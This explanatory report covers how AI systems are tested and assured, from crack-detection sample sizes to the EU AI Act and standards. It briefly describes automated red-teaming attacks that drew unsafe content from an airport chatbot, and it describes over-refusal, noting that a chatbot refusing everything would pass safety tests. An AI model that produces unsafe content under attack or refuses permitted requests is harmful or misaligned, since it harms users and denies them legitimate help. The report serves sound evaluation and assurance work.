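A tool can pass overall and still do badly on one kind of crack. Suppose it passes after missing two of 124 long cracks, but both were among the ten on the trailing edge, the thin rear edge of the blade. Its measured miss rate there is 20%, and with so few cracks the true rate could be as high as 51%. To support the 5% claim separately for four parts of the blade, testers would need at least 59 cracks in each, or 236 altogether.

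For software that assesses people, the groups are usually defined by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. According to AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Fairly examined a tool that screens job candidates by measuring impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. An impact ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for another. Combining the characteristics can reveal a problem that testing them separately would miss, because a tool might select women and each ethnic group at acceptable rates overall but reject most women from one ethnic group. The combined groups are smaller, so the test needs more candidates.

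IMDA calls such comparisons parity testing. It distinguishes them from perturbation testing, in which the tester changes one attribute of an input, such as the sex of an applicant, and checks whether the decision changes.

Testers can also darken or blur photographs of blades. They know that the crack is still there, so they don't need to inspect the blade again. But artificial blur may differ from the blur in photographs from a drone in gusty wind. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that small changes in the distribution of data can greatly reduce performance. An operator who wants to fly at dusk should ask for tests on real photographs taken at dusk, with their own 59 cracks, or accept that the claim does not cover dusk.

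### Testing the planner as well as the model

The maintenance planner decides which of the model's alarms lead to repairs. In the batch of 10,000 photographs, the planner sees 1,085 marks, of which 95 are cracks. If the planner wrongly rejects one in ten of the real ones, crews learn of 85 or 86 of the 100 cracks. Together, the model and the planner miss more than 14% of the cracks, compared with 5% for the model alone.

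To measure the combined figure, the testers could give several planners a normal week's marks, without telling them which are real, and count the cracks for which they order a repair. The mix of cracks and shadows has to be realistic, because a planner who sees few shadows in the test has no reason to grow careless. The planners should also have the same time per photograph as they get at work.

Assessors can easily leave this test out. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) links the Act's requirements to methods for verifying them. It divides the methods into controls, which concern processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. Five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. An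 assessor who used only those oversight methods would establish that the planner can reject a mark, but not how often the planner rejects the wrong one. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive.

### What the technical standards add

The developer and the operator don't have to invent all this. Several technical standards set out methods and definitions, although many are still drafts.

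| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well models classify | Published in 2022; wider replacement in draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Part 1 (overview) and part 2 (formal methods) published; part 3 (statistical methods) in draft |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published in 2023; new edition in preparation |
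| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI systems | Part 2 (overview) published in 2025; parts on verification and validation, red teaming and generative AI to follow |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language-processing systems | In draft |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | European draft |

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is the most directly useful for the blade model, because it gives both companies the same definitions of recall and precision. It also covers statistical tests for whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would explain. Its replacement, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, will also cover regression (predicting a quantity, such as the length of a crack), clustering and recommendation. ISO/IEC registered that draft in May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

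A quality model is a list of the properties that make a product good, arranged under headings. The model in ISO/IEC 25059, for example, places robustness under reliability. A developer can use the list to check that the test plan covers every property, but still has to find a way to measure each one. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed ISO/IEC 25059 among the standards under development in July 2026.

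The 42119 series covers test planning. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in November 2025, explains how to apply the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose tests based on the risks. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has separate sections on testing data, testing models and measuring coverage, meaning how much of the system or its range of inputs the tests have exercised.

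Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series reached a final draft in 2026. Its scope includes how AI components interact with the rest of the system (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview by the certification company SGS, part 7, on red teaming, is still under development. Part 8 will cover generative systems that take text as input and produce text.

#### What a formal proof covers

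Formal methods can prove mathematically that a neural network meets a requirement, which sampling cannot do. Part 2 of the 24029 series (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to apply them. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement precisely, and run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

For example, the blade developer could take a photograph in which the model correctly finds a crack and ask whether the model would still find it if the brightness of every pixel changed by up to 5%. Nobody could check this by trying every possible picture, because even a colour image of ten pixels by ten has 256³⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 700 digits. A proof would show that the model finds the crack under every permitted change, while a counterexample would give the developer a picture on which the model fails.

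ISO/IEC points out that such a guarantee is local: it applies only to the photograph in question, so a proof for 59 photographs does not cover a sixtieth. Global properties, which hold for all inputs, are easier to state when each input has a meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system that takes in speeds and distances. A single pixel means very little by itself, and it is hard to write "every photograph of a cracked blade" as a mathematical condition. The developer would therefore use formal methods alongside the sampling test. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the draft on statistical methods, is meant to complement formal methods.

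In ISO/IEC TS 4213, "sensitivity" means recall, and a high value is good. ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses the same word for how far a network's output varies when its inputs change.

#### Pass marks

The published standards in the table deal with how to measure and test. None sets a pass mark for a product, so whoever uses them decides what result to require. Judging by its title, the European draft on computer vision is about "evaluation methods". As of July 2026, Portail Qualité's list of major European drafts included standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity, but no separate standard on accuracy and robustness in general.

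Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot set performance thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and that sector profiles add the thresholds. A profile for clinical triage might set a minimum sensitivity and specificity, while one for railways would use the same tests with different thresholds. If someone wrote a profile for wind turbines, an operator could cite it in a contract instead of negotiating a threshold.

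Their argument is compatible with general rules about evidence. A standard could require every developer to publish a confidence interval with each safety-relevant metric, as Bisconti and Galisai recommend. The developer with 12 misses in 400 would then have to report "3%, and possibly as high as 4.8%", whatever limit the parties had chosen.

### Language models and Singapore's pilot

A blade either has a crack or it doesn't. But suppose the developer adds a language model that writes a report on each blade for the repair crew. Two good reports on the same blade may have almost no words in common, and the model may write a different one if it is run again.

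The Global AI Assurance Pilot is one of the larger attempts to find out how people test AI systems in practice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to use at least one language model or similar model and be in use or intended for use. An outside party had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it. The applications included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and an anti-money-laundering tool, and 12 of the 17 kept a person in the workflow.

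The parties spent much of their time deciding what to test. Fifteen of the 17 tests covered inaccuracy or lack of robustness. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Only five used standard public benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. In AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a health chatbot, the testers found fixed or universal test sets inadequate for an application that depends so heavily on context.

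The pilot is good evidence of what testers do and where they struggle. The organisers did not seek access to the results, so it is not evidence that the applications worked or that the tests would have revealed faults. A successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has been running since July 2025.

#### A hospital summary

AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), one of the pilot's case studies, describes the testing of an application at Changi General Hospital that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight key facts and recommends when the patient should return. The testing firm SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports for which doctors and hospital staff had prepared the correct answers. One of its two main checks compared the extracted facts with the correct ones. The other did the same for the recommendations, using a computer program of the medical guideline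 to show what followed from a given set of facts.

Sometimes the application extracted a fact wrongly but still recommended the right interval. If several facts lead to the same recommendation, an error in one may make no difference. A test of final outputs would have counted these cases as successes, but the same mistake could harm the next patient. The blade tool could similarly send a crew to the right blade because it misclassified a stain as a second crack.

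The results are confidential. The test used 100 reports, so even if the application made no errors, it could show only that the error rate is below 3%. The testers suggested using 1,000 examples in future, which could show an error rate below 0.3%.

#### Grading open-ended answers

Testers can make a free-text answer easier to grade by splitting it into separate claims. IMDA defines precision as the share of the application's claims that are correct, and completeness as the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the ideal answer. If a blade report should contain five claims, and the model makes four, of which three are correct, its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%.

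Averages can still mislead. *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries* reports an overall accuracy of 82.2% for AI summaries of medical studies, but it also reports critical inaccuracies in 7.2% of sentences and critical omissions in 8.9%. If critical inaccuracies were independent, more than half of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Some claims also matter more than others. A blade report should fail if it gives a crack's length as 2 centimetres instead of 20, even if the serial number, weather and date are correct.

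Human experts are slow and expensive, so 14 of the pilot's testers used a second language model to grade the answers, a method called "LLM as a judge". These models can recognise a paraphrase, which simple word-matching cannot, but IMDA warns that they may grade inconsistently between runs and may favour longer answers. In a guest column in the pilot's report, PwC adds that a judge from the same family of models as the application might be biased, though PwC had not observed this in its own work.

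A weak grader makes a test weaker than its size suggests. If the grader detects only 80% of wrong answers, an application that is wrong 5% of the time appears wrong only 4% of the time, and testers need 74 passes in a row instead of 59 to support the 5% claim. Testers can know the grader's detection rate only if experts have graded a sample of the same answers, including enough wrong ones to measure it. Thirteen of the pilot's testers used human reviewers, in part to calibrate the automated graders.

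Some tests don't need a judge: SoftServe checked the hospital application with ordinary computer code because the facts and the guideline had definite right answers. The blade developer could also use code to check the length and position of each crack, and use the judge only for questions such as whether a crew would understand the report.

#### Repeated runs and leaked questions

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If an application answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, a single run will usually succeed, but the application has only a 35% chance of answering correctly in all of ten runs. IMDA recommends repeating runs on at least part of the test set. Because the exact wording will vary, Bisconti and Galisai suggest treating a result as reproducible when the measured properties stay stable.

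Running the same 59 questions ten times shows how consistent the application is on those questions, but it is not equivalent to asking 590 independent ones. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are reasonable for covering a subject, but 50 prompts without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below 6%, and 30 prompts without a failure support only a claim that it is below 10%.

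Public test questions can also inflate scores, because developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which can include benchmarks and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can work out 70% of the others. It will score 79% on the test, but only 70% on an operator's questions if they are all new to it. This kind of leakage is harder to prevent, because the company testing an application often did not train the model inside it and cannot inspect the training data. The safest remedy is to write new questions from the operator's own documents and keep them private.

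Testers also have to record the exact instructions that the application gives the model. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) reports that adding generic rules to those instructions made a model better at following instructions but worse at other tasks. A test result therefore applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions and connected software.

#### Attacks, refusals and agents

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. The firm PRISM Eval used an automated tool to make thousands of attempts to draw unsafe content from Changi Airport's chatbot. The results show which attacks work, but not how often ordinary travellers will see unsafe content, because they rarely attack a chatbot. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the failure rate may be far below 5% in normal use but close to 100% against an attacker who can repeat the successful attacks.

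A chatbot that refuses every question will pass every test for unsafe content, just as a model that marks every photograph as showing a crack will miss no cracks. The airport's testers therefore also measured how often the chatbot refused requests it should have answered.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets a pass mark for such systems. It sends 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or inappropriate answers, and by default requires 95% of the answers to be safe, which allows 80 failures. For the most serious risks, such as advice that could badly mislead citizens, a single failure requires investigation whatever the overall score. IMDA calls such limits "hard gates". The blade operator could likewise accept up to 5% misses overall but reject the tool if it misses any crack longer than a metre.

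Agents are even harder to test. Suppose the blade developer adds an agent that reads the report, checks the weather, orders a crane, locks the turbine and books a crew. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only 82% of bookings without an error. Testers have to check what the agent did, including side effects such as cancelling another crew's job, as well as its closing message that the crew is on its way. AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to test agents' intermediate steps, but only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent. IMDA leaves methods for testing agents to later versions of its guide.

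The 59-trial calculation also applies to agents if the operator wants to claim that fewer than 5% of bookings go wrong. The developer cannot order 59 real cranes for the trials, so it has to test the agent in a simulated booking system. The assurance case then needs evidence that the simulation responds as the real system would, for example when the crane company has no crane free that week.

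## Keeping an assurance claim valid after the system changes

A test result applies only to the tested version and conditions. For this reason, DNV argued in its October 2023 announcement of the companion practices that ordinary certificates suit AI badly. Its certificates are normally valid for three to five years, but DNV said a certificate for an AI-enabled system "could be invalidated with each collected data point", because mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years while AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds. Taken literally, this would require the wind-farm operator to have the blade tool reassessed after every photograph.

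### When a new data point matters

The literal reading is right for a model that keeps learning in service. If the blade model adjusts itself each time the maintenance planner accepts or rejects a mark, the first adjustment makes it a different model from the one the testers examined. The difference is probably small at first but could be large after a thousand adjustments. If a hurried planner keeps dismissing faint cracks as shadows, the model learns to stop reporting them, so the planner can no longer correct it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

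Many vision models are frozen, meaning the developer trains them once and delivers a fixed file that new photographs don't change. If the blades, the camera and the flying conditions also stay within the range the tests covered, the evidence is as good after three years as on the first day, and DNV's warning overstates the problem.

A model that hasn't changed can still perform worse over time as blades become stained and pitted. Engineers call this drift. A single photograph, such as the first of a newly coated blade, can show that an assumption has failed, even though it doesn't cause drift.

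On its web page for the recommended practice, DNV now says more mildly that each data point "can impact system performance". The 2023 announcement also contains a more workable rule, that assurance should happen continuously or at least as often as the system changes. Under this rule, a frozen model with two new versions a year would need two re-assessments a year and regular checks on the conditions in between. In March 2026 DNV added real-time monitoring to the list. It is also contributing to CertifAI, a project developing methods for what DNV calls continuous certification.

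According to the amended text of the EU AI Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The notified body must also carry out periodic audits, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

### Four kinds of change

How much evidence the parties have to renew depends on what has changed.

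| What changes | Example | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer retrains it | Camera tests, flight records, the collection of measured cracks | Miss and false-alarm rates, and any formal proofs about the old network |
| The input data | Blades become stained, or the operator coats them | Results for the old conditions | The miss rate on photographs of the changed blades |
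| The use | The operator relies on the tool to decide whether a turbine may run above a footpath | The measured miss rate, if the photographs are of the same kind | The acceptable miss rate, the risk assessment and the top claim |
| The surrounding system | New scheduling software, or an end to human inspections | The model's test results, if its inputs are the same | Tests of everything from the photograph to the finished repair |

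A change of use is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed and the measured miss rate is still correct. But the operator accepted a 5% miss rate for planning repairs, not for protecting walkers.

Several changes often happen together. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The use, the input data and the system have all changed, so very little of the original evidence still applies.

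A change can also damage a part of the system that nobody has altered. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn of deterioration afterwards. The second program sets its alarm limits according to the first one's risk score. When the first supplier recalibrates its model on a newer group of patients, its estimates for elderly patients improve, but the alarms may become less reliable because the scores no longer mean what they meant when the second supplier tested them.

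### Noticing that the miss rate has risen

Suppose the blade model finds 95% of long cracks when it enters service, and the operator wants to know if this falls to 90%, which would double the number of missed cracks. The parties accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall to 90%. The usual approximation for the number of cracks they need is:

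n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 149

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The operator therefore needs about 150 cracks that somebody has located independently. Of these, a model that still finds 95% would miss seven or eight on average, and one that finds 90% would miss 15. The operator would raise the alarm at 13 or more misses. Because misses come in whole numbers, the operator would detect the fall only about 75% of the time with this rule, so a cautious operator would collect somewhat more cracks.

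If one photograph in 100 shows a long crack, 150 cracks require 15,000 photographs. One complete round of a 50-turbine wind farm, with 100 photographs of each blade, produces that many. If the operator flies two rounds a year, a fall in performance could go unnoticed for six months, or for a year if the first test fails to detect it.

Labelling the photographs costs more than taking them. With a specificity of 90%, the model flags about 1,600 of the 15,000 photographs, and the planner looks at those anyway. The missed cracks are in the other 13,400, and somebody has to check all of those to find out whether the model missed seven or 15.

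The operator in this example has a cheaper source of labels, because human inspectors still examine every blade at fixed intervals. If they visit soon after a drone flight and record what they find before they see the tool's marks, the operator can also use their reports to test the tool. An operator who cancels those inspections to save money loses both a safeguard and the best way to check the tool.

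Counting the model's marks does not reliably reveal a loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, the expected number of marks in 10,000 photographs drops from 1,085 to 1,080, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 30.

Monitoring the assumptions is much easier. Software can check the distance, sharpness and brightness of every photograph, and the maintenance log shows when a blade has been coated. The parties can attach a trigger to each assumption. For example, if more than 2% of a week's photographs come from beyond 8 metres, the developer has to test the model at that distance before anyone relies on the results. Triggers work within days but respond only to causes someone thought to measure. The 150-crack test can also reveal unforeseen causes but may take months, so the operator has reason to use both.

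Testing more often makes a false alarm more likely, because chance results add up as they do in repeated acceptance tests. An unchanged model tested every month would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year.

### Testing and releasing a new version

When the developer retrains the model, the quickest check is a regression test, in which engineers run the new version on stored test photographs and compare its answers with the old version's. They should compare the answers crack by crack, because the totals can match even when the two versions miss different cracks. For example, each version might miss 12 of 400 long cracks, but the old version might have found eight of the 12 that the new version missed.

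Stored photographs cannot show how the model performs on blades that have changed since the photographs were taken. They also become less informative with repeated use, because developers work on the cracks that the last version missed. The model may eventually do well on those 400 cracks without having improved on any others. Important releases therefore need new test data.

Small losses can also add up. If the miss rate rises by half a percentage point with each of six updates, it goes from 3% to 6%, although every version looks almost as good as the one before. Detecting a single step from 3% to 3.5%, with the same error rates as before, would require testing on about 7,600 cracks. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by comparing each version with the one the assessor originally accepted.

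Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The new version first processes the operator's photographs in the background, while the operator still relies on the old version to identify blades that need attention. An expert checks the photographs on which the two versions disagree. This is far less work than checking every photograph, but it won't reveal cracks that both versions miss. The operator then switches a few turbines to the new version, and later the rest, keeping the old version ready in case it needs to switch back.

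The AI Act may already apply to a high-risk system during a staged release. The Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. According to Schnurr, the Act does not make clear whether a provider who tries an updated version on some users of an existing service is still doing development work or already deploying a modified system. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people concerned.

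If the retrained model still meets its guarantee under the old assumptions, the camera supplier and the operator do not need to change their assurance modules. If the new version needs sharper photographs, the assessor must also recheck whether the camera delivers them.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

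Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that "may affect" compliance. Article 3, which is binding, uses the stricter wording "is affected". Under that wording, the developer of a retrained blade model may not know whether the modification is substantial until engineers have tested it, so regression results would help to settle the legal question too.

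Who decides whether a change requires a new assessment depends on the assessment procedure. A provider with a notified body's certificate under the Act's own procedure must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Providers of safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, so the blade developer would have to make this decision alone, and an authority might later disagree.

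Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which providers don't have to repeat tests in a new assessment for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This resembles DNV's modular approach, and a provider who has divided the argument into modules will find it easier to show which aspects are unaffected.

The operator can also make a substantial modification. Suppose the operator wants fewer false alarms and uses the settings menu to make the model ignore faint marks, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 9%. If the developer's assessment covered that setting, the change was foreseen. If it did not, and the tool is high-risk, the operator may have legally become the provider and taken on all of a provider's duties. The same can happen if the operator gives a tool that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, such as deciding when turbines may run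 above a footpath.

The original developer must then help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that the tool is not to be turned into a high-risk system. An operator who ignores such a clause could be required to give the authorities an assessment but lack the information to carry it out.

According to Schnurr, it remains uncertain whether some changes count as substantial modifications, including routine retraining on similar data, changed settings and a new underlying model. The Commission planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr also suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification,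 but warns that the checks would add to providers' work.

### Changes agreed in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes before the first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also list them in the instructions for use, so the buyer can see which changes to expect. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

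The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, has developed this idea in more detail. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of the device's application, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each one.

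The FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The blade developer could write a plan with the same three parts:

1. **Modification:** Engineers retrain the model every three months on new photographs of dry fibreglass blades, without changing the network's design.
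2. **Method:** They release a version only if it misses no more than six of 400 fresh long cracks, which supports a 3% limit with 95% confidence.
3. **Impact:** They estimate how many more cracks would go unrepaired if a poor version passed, and explain how the operator would return to the old one.

The plan does not cover coated blades or offshore turbines, so either would require a separate assessment. At one crack per 100 photographs, collecting 400 fresh cracks takes 40,000 photographs, which is more than the 50-turbine wind farm collects in a year, so the developer would have to pool photographs from several similar wind farms or retrain less often.

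The American and European arrangements differ mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA examines it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a notified body may do so for some systems, but a provider who assesses its own system also judges its own plan. That provider has an incentive to describe future changes broadly, because a broad description avoids later assessments. If a provider writes only "We will retrain the model as necessary", it has set no limit and specified no test, and an authority would have good reason to find that the change was not determined in advance. An operator who has asked for an assurance case can raise the same objection before buying the system.

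### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the AI system's life. Providers must do this "actively and systematically", so they cannot just wait for complaints. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems, which would include the hospital's two programs. The monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to the uses in Annex III.

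The Act doesn't specify how many cracks a provider should check each year or how many misses should lead to action. A voluntary standard or a contract can set those numbers, as the 150-crack test does.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider of what they find. If they control the input data, they must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The pilots' decision to stay 12 metres from the blades instead of 8 could therefore create a legal problem for the operator of a high-risk tool, as well as a gap in the assurance case.

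Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months may be too short for a tool that inspects turbine blades. If the tool misses a crack in March and an inspector finds it the following February, the developer will need the March records to work out what went wrong.

If the blade tool is not high-risk, none of these duties applies, so the operator has to write monitoring into the contract, including who pays for the labels and who may see the results.

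### When the supplier changes the model

Many developers build on a model that belongs to another company. The language model that writes reports for the repair crews might run on its supplier's servers, and the supplier might replace it overnight. The combination of model, instructions and software that the testers examined would then no longer exist, even though the blade developer had not changed any code. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a hiring tool switches to a newer general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it.

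Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs. But Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in such a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. A provider could therefore remain responsible for a system that has changed without the provider's knowledge, unless the agreement requires the supplier to report changes.

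The agreement should fix the version of the model and say how long the supplier will keep it available. It should also let the developer use the old and new versions side by side for long enough to compare them. If experts need three weeks to grade a new set of blade reports, two weeks' notice is too short. A small developer may be unable to get these terms from a large supplier. It could instead run its own copy of a model with downloadable weights. No supplier could alter that copy, but the developer would have to maintain and secure it.

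Developers can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same inputs every day. A frozen vision model should put the same marks on the same 50 photographs, so the developer should investigate any difference. For a language model, the developer would instead compare measured properties of the output, such as how many reports give the correct length for a known crack.

The developer can also design the system so that the most important claims don't depend on the supplier's language model. Ordinary software could compare the crack length and position in every report with the vision model's measurements, and hold back any report that doesn't match. If that check works, the claim that crews receive the measured length and position would still hold after the language model changes. The developer would still have to retest whether crews can understand the new reports.

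## How EU law gives some voluntary standards legal effect

If the developer of a high-risk blade tool has followed a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal, an authority must presume that the tool meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer that has not followed such a standard has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption, even if its test results for a similar tool are the same.

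### From legal requirement to citation

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated products by setting "essential requirements", which name a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with, and leaving the technical details to standards. For example, the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard could specify which photographs to collect and which metrics to calculate.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, it sent the first one for AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It replaced that request in 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects on which it asked for standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity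 assessment.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, and anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials had registered as observers in the committee. They explain the law and point out problems early, but do not vote or write the text.

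The Commission then assesses the finished standard. It can hire consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own AI Office and its Joint Research Centre. The assessors' checklist requires a standard to be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

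If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which lawyers call citation. A member state or the European Parliament can later object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard has a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An annex to each cited standard, usually called Annex ZA, matches its clauses to articles of the law. Providers can follow just part of a standard and receive the presumption for that part.

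The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the tool does not comply, for example with evidence that the model misses 20% of long cracks on 15-year-old blades. Without the presumption, the blade developer would have to convince the authority that its tests were adequate.

The presumption covers only what the standard specifies. Suppose a cited standard specified how providers should choose representative photographs and calculate a confidence interval, but left the acceptable miss rate to them. A provider that followed it would have a presumption in its favour about how it measured misses, but would still have to defend 5% as an acceptable miss rate.

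EU law can also presume compliance without relying on an AI standard. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This would help the developer show that the system is secure against hackers, but not that it detects cracks reliably.

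### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself as a substitute for harmonised standards. It adopts them as binding decisions, with the involvement of a committee of member-state representatives. A provider who follows them receives the same presumption of conformity as one who follows a cited standard.

The Commission can do this only if it has already requested a standard and the request has failed in one of four ways:

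- No European standards body accepted it.
- The standard did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standard does not comply with the request.

A further condition is that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. If one is cited later, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

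Providers are under more pressure to follow common specifications than harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard has to show that its system meets the law, while one that does not follow a common specification has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent to the specification.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps. Guidance could help the blade developer interpret Article 15, but it would not give the tool a presumption of conformity.

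### Self-assessment or an outside body

Article 43 sets out how a provider must show compliance before it sells a high-risk system. In self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its own quality-management system, technical documentation and development process. In the other main procedure, a notified body examines the quality-management system and the documentation. Harmonised standards affect the choice of procedure only for some systems.

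| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | What applying the standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III) | The provider or a notified body | The provider may choose self-assessment |
| Other uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | The provider | The burden of proof, but not the procedure |
| Products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires | The manufacturer may keep an option to self-assess, if the product law offers one |

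A company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd by their faces can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the high-risk requirements. If there are none, or if it has applied only part of a standard, it has to go to a notified body. A high-risk blade tool falls under critical infrastructure, so its developer would do the assessment itself, with or without such standards. A cited standard would help this developer mainly if an authority later questioned the assessment.

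Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. The amended Article 43, in European Union Regulation 2026/1744, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. If only the accuracy standard were missing, the manufacturer would need an outside body to assess the product.

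Wind turbines are machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved out of this procedure. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on standards cited under the AI Act. This would matter if a turbine manufacturer built the blade tool into its machines as a safety component.

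### EN 18286, the first cited standard

So far only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for the quality-management system that providers of high-risk systems must have under Article 17. The Commission asked for a new standard because it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, citing differences between that standard and the AI Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

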